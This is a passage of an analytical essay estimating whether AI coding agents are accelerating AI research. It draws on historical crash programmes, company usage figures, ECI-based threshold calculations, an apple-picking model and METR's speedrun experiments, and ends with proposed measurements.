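The crash programmes expanded their factories, test stands and supplies of raw materials along with their engineering staff. Even a reliable estimate of λ from Apollo would therefore be too optimistic for a surge of AI labour on a fixed stock of chips.

Research was a minority of the effort in both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most, or under 2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. Universities did other research, but builders and plant operators made up most of the total. At NASA and its contractors, scientists and engineers were between a fifth and a quarter of the staff, and many of them were designing or checking hardware. Dreier counts about 80 per cent of Apollo's cost under research and development, but that budget heading also covered building and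 flying the rockets.

The fixed goals of these programmes make it even harder to estimate r from them. A bomb either explodes or it does not, so there is no agreed measure of how good the Manhattan Project had made it by 1944. Estimating r also requires knowing how progress slows as a technology keeps improving, but these programmes wound down once they had reached their goals. Their planners could also describe a feasible target in advance, whereas AI researchers trying to double software efficiency repeatedly have no such description of what they are looking for.

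In one respect, the historical cases may understate what AI labour could do, because finding and training people takes time and many of them leave. In the Manhattan Project, construction crews lost an average of 17 per cent of their workers a month at Oak Ridge and 20 per cent at Hanford. Wellerstein estimates that the project had at most 125,310 jobs at any one time but had to hire almost four times that many people by August 1945. AI systems would not resign, and each new copy would start with the full skills of the original. A company could also switch off copies it no longer needed, so it would avoid the NIH's problem of stranded young scientists.

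But slow recruitment also gave the programmes time to prepare. NASA's crewed-spacecraft team grew from 35 scientists and engineers in October 1958 to 1,514 in June 1963, according to American Spacecraft's *Personnel Growth*. Meanwhile, the agency set up a new centre near Houston, enlarged its launch site in Florida and learned from the Mercury flights what the next spacecraft would need. An AI company could multiply its research staff by the same factor of 43 in an afternoon, which would leave no time for these preparations.

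## The first surge of AI labour in AI research

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies began to add AI labour much faster than they had ever hired people. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs over many steps with little supervision, took over a growing share of the research work. These two years provide the first evidence from outside the previously observed range of research inputs, though nearly all of it comes from AI companies' reports about themselves.

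### Growth in AI labour

The 100-fold rise that OpenAI reported over six months was in a share of its research compute, and OpenAI gave no starting level, so the statement does not show how much AI labour the company uses. OpenAI's later spending figures, which value the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, are more informative.

| 2026 | Typical researcher's daily spending on agents | Spending at the 90th percentile |
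|---|---|---|
| July | $162 | not given |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The July figure comes from Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування*, the August figures from Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and the later ones from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A typical researcher's use rose about 15-fold in three months. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour for a junior AI researcher, $2,400 would pay for two days of human work. OpenAI probably pays less than its list prices to run the agents, but AI labour is no longer a minor input.

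According to the Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents' working time also grew from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, counting eight hours of continuous operation as a workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total research labour would have risen 4.5-fold, from 1.5 to 6.7 workdays per researcher per day.

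The two are not equivalent, because agents still fail often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the software that serves models to users. Staff may also have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents improved, so the rates do not measure ability alone.

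The available figures for Anthropic measure activity rather than hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite a company report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the same report, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of comparisons in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 Claude models.

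### Signs of faster progress

More code and more experiments do not necessarily mean faster progress. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but Help Net Security reports that the company linked this to more available compute as well as wider use of agents.

OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving users by 20 per cent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. That is a 1.25-fold gain in software efficiency, or about ten weeks of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the model rather than the engineers who worked with it.

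The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's finding that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that software efficiency has the same effect. If better software accounted for all of the extra 2.4 points a year, its logarithmic growth rate would have risen by 0.37, or about a third, taking software progress from threefold a year to 4.3-fold. But larger training runs could also explain the difference, and so could the different periods and versions of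 the index. These data therefore show at most a modest acceleration so far.

A staff survey suggests something similar. OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. Suppose that research effort follows the Cobb-Douglas formula with a compute weight of α. If both trades leave a team equally productive, then

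0.7^α = 0.6^(1 − α)

which gives an α of 0.59. This happens to match the compute share of 59 per cent in OpenAI's 2024 budget. The agents would then be worth a factor of 1/0.7^0.59, or 23 per cent more research effort. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they come from people who use the agents every day, and 23 per cent is far below what the growth in usage might suggest.

### The 15 per cent threshold

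Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to estimate how far AI research is from self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit growth in software efficiency) > 1

Growth is measured in natural logarithms, so the last number is 6.5. Their growth figures imply that r is one, so the middle number must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

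To see why, suppose that software efficiency rises by a factor of e, which adds 6.5 points to the ECI. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, effort also rises by a factor of e. With r equal to one, this eventually raises software efficiency by another factor of e. Each gain then produces another of the same size, and if each point raised effort by more than 15 per cent, the gains would grow. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

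It is hard to measure how much productivity actually rises with each point a model gains. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, and assume that AI was not yet making engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If that gain is spread evenly over the 16 points, productivity rises by about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16).

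This reading is generous, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and because faster human work speeds up only part of the research. The table repeats the calculation with lower estimates, including the range from METR's survey of technical workers, and shows how high r would have to be for self-sustaining acceleration. It assumes a rise of 16 points throughout.

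| Estimated gain from AI | Growth per ECI point | r needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, Anthropic staff | 8.7% | 1.8 |
| 2-fold, METR survey, upper figure | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| 1.4-fold, METR survey, lower figure | 2.1% | 7.3 |
| 1.23-fold, from OpenAI's survey | 1.3% | 12 |

Comparing 9 with 15 makes the first row look more reassuring than it is, because an r of 1.8 is within the range of published estimates. Ho's guess that software improves 10-fold a year implies an r of 2.0. Someone who accepts both his guess and the fourfold gain should conclude that AI research has already crossed the threshold. The lower rows would require returns well above any credible estimate for AI software.

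Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 per cent per point and an r of one, each gain in software leads to another that is 56 per cent as large on a log scale. The series sums to 1/(1 − 0.56), so the loop would eventually make software progress about 2.3 times as fast as without AI labour.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the 9 per cent to rise. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, although all of these models were major advances in their time. The 9 per cent is also an average, which can obscure recent changes. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the response would be 17 per cent per point over those eight. In METR's summary, two of the nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

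### The apple-picking model

The calibration treats human labour, AI labour and compute as parts of one total. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) consider agents that cannot do everything people can, and compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while agents pick the low apples quickly but cannot reach the rest.

Let h be the share of improvements within the agents' reach, H and G the spending on people and agents, and u and v the rates at which each finds improvements per dollar. Then

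share left to find = h × e^(−uH − vG) + (1 − h) × e^(−uH)

The first term covers improvements that both agents and people can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Spending on agents shrinks only the first term. Suppose agents can find 30 per cent of the improvements, and find them 20 times as fast per dollar as people do, and that $1 million spent on people would find 63 per cent of all the improvements.

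| Spent on agents | Spending on people that would achieve the same |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | $56,000 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $1 million | $357,000 |
| $10 million | $357,000 |

A thousandfold increase in spending raises the value of the agents' work just over sixfold, and the last tenfold increase adds no noticeable value. The cheapest plan is to spend about $105,000 on agents and any further money on people. A second copy of the agent would mostly find what the first had already found.

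This failure of extrapolation is distinct from those caused by a shortage of compute or a limit on software. Under the Jones law, research is equally difficult whoever does it. In the apple-picking model, the returns to human effort can follow the Jones law exactly while the returns to more copies of the same agent fall to zero. An r estimated from human research then provides little evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in those copies.

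Each new AI system can still reach higher in the tree, so the model predicts a jump in progress after every release, followed by a plateau. Frequent releases would make total progress look smooth. The process sustains itself if the improvements found by one generation extend the next generation's reach by more than the previous extension. For example, suppose that extending the reach by 1 per cent of the tree's height exposes 2 per cent of all improvements, and that finding those extends the reach by another 1.2 per cent. Progress then accelerates until the remaining improvements become too sparse.

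Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by around 11 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty describe the known AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun as shallow, with gains of about 1 per cent each, whereas an optimiser invented by people cut training time by 21 per cent. They equate what the agents of March 2026 could do on such a problem with about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, so the estimate is rough.

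### What agents achieved per dollar

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. In July 2026, METR estimated the horizon for six models on the NanoGPT speedrun. Each agent started from a March 2026 record, had access to 32 chips, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement.

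When METR rechecked the results, it found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement distinguishable from random variation in training times. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 reduced training time by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and about 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's, and called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

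METR also varied the assumed cost of human work. Since the horizon is the point where the two curves cross, each assumption reveals how much the agent had gained by then:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Gain at that point | GPT-5.5: horizon | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

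From the second row to the third, spending rises more than fourfold, while the gain rises by less than a tenth. The $14,400 exceeds the limit for a run, so that row presumably carries the final result forward. The apple-picking model predicts this plateau, but the result comes from one heavily optimised problem that earlier agents had already worked on. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. By contrast, one of the two human contributors METR interviewed said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

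Other tests show a similar plateau. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents working on AI research problems typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent much of the remaining budget on debugging and repeated experiments. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained a model, and those that used more chip time did not produce better ones. That comparison is weaker evidence because the agents also differed in ability.

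*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well newer models choose experiments and interpret the results. On eight research tasks, each model or human expert directed the same coding agent, with up to 40 hours on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best expert on each task to reach the same score, at roughly a thirtieth of an expert's average cost. The 95 per cent interval for its compute advantage is 1.15-fold to 4.4-fold. When an agent does better than people at every budget, the curves never cross, so there is no longer an expenditure horizon.

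Whether progress has accelerated depends on the measure. The efficiency with which leading models use compute to reach a given result has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts, using the full compute budget, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the results may overstate progress in real research, because the tasks give quick, clear feedback.

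### Reasons for a weak response

Low returns are one explanation for the small effect on overall progress. With a labour weight of one third, a 4.5-fold rise in labour would raise research effort only 1.6-fold, even if an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's. Under the Jones law, progress would then be 64 per cent faster with λ = 1, 28 per cent faster with λ = 0.5 and 16 per cent faster with λ = 0.3. The ECI comparison allows for a speed-up of up to about a third, so it is compatible with the two lower values of λ and with no effect.

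Slow adoption could explain the same result. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its people. By October the heaviest users were spending almost ten times as much on agents as the median researcher, so many staff may not yet have learned to organise their work around them. People also supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's staff. If companies have used agents mainly to carry out human plans, the figures do not measure what agents could do with more freedom.

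A lag would be the least surprising explanation. Developers must test a new method, include it in a training run and release the model before any benefit can appear in the ECI. An analyst who divided the growth rates too early would mistake this delay for low returns. Suppose that agents account for 5 per cent of research spending and their use grows 100-fold every six months. Total effort would then grow at about 1.5 a year instead of 1.1. If software still tripled every year, the ratio of software growth to effort growth would fall from 1.0 to 0.7 even if the true r had not changed.

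These explanations lead to different predictions. If the delay is the cause, models released in 2027 should improve faster even if companies stop adding agents. If adoption is the cause, progress should speed up as more teams reorganise, even if the agents don't get better. Under the apple-picking model, neither the delayed gains nor wider adoption would help for long without more capable models. If compute is the main constraint, more capable models would help only to the extent that they got more out of each experiment.

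### Proposed measurements

Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments inside AI companies that would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Companies normally give more resources to their most promising projects, so without randomisation, extra resources would look more productive than they are. Such trials would be expensive, but using AI labour instead of human labour would make them cheaper and would also test the input that forecasters care about.

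The cheapest version is a survey. Managers would estimate how much faster they would make progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The third answer would be especially valuable because doubling all inputs multiplies the pace by 2^λ. Suppose the answers were 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7 times the current pace. The 1.7 implies a λ of about 0.77. It also exceeds 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56, which suggests that labour and compute each become more useful when the other is plentiful, as they do when ρ is negative. Managers' guesses would be a poor substitute for a trial, but even a survey of this kind appears not to have been published.

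Cunningham and colleagues also propose measuring new methods at several model sizes. This would separate gains due to research from gains that appear only because training runs grow, which the ECI calibration cannot do. They suggest a randomised trial of how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model, since existing surveys compare using AI with not using it. They also want to plot progress on real training problems against spending, with separate curves for agents alone, people alone, and people assisted by agents. METR's study of the speedrun had no curve for people assisted by agents, although companies mostly use agents in such mixed teams.

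Companies could settle other questions by publishing data they already hold, including annual research spending, a price index to adjust it, the shares that go to salaries, experiments and AI labour, and the training compute of models since 2024. A breakdown of staff into researchers and engineers would replace crude headcounts, and a record of which technical advances came from AI would be more informative than the volume of code. OpenAI supports a legal duty to report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's reports would be more useful if they gave the share of research spending that goes to AI labour, which would help readers estimate growth in total effort from the 100-fold rise.
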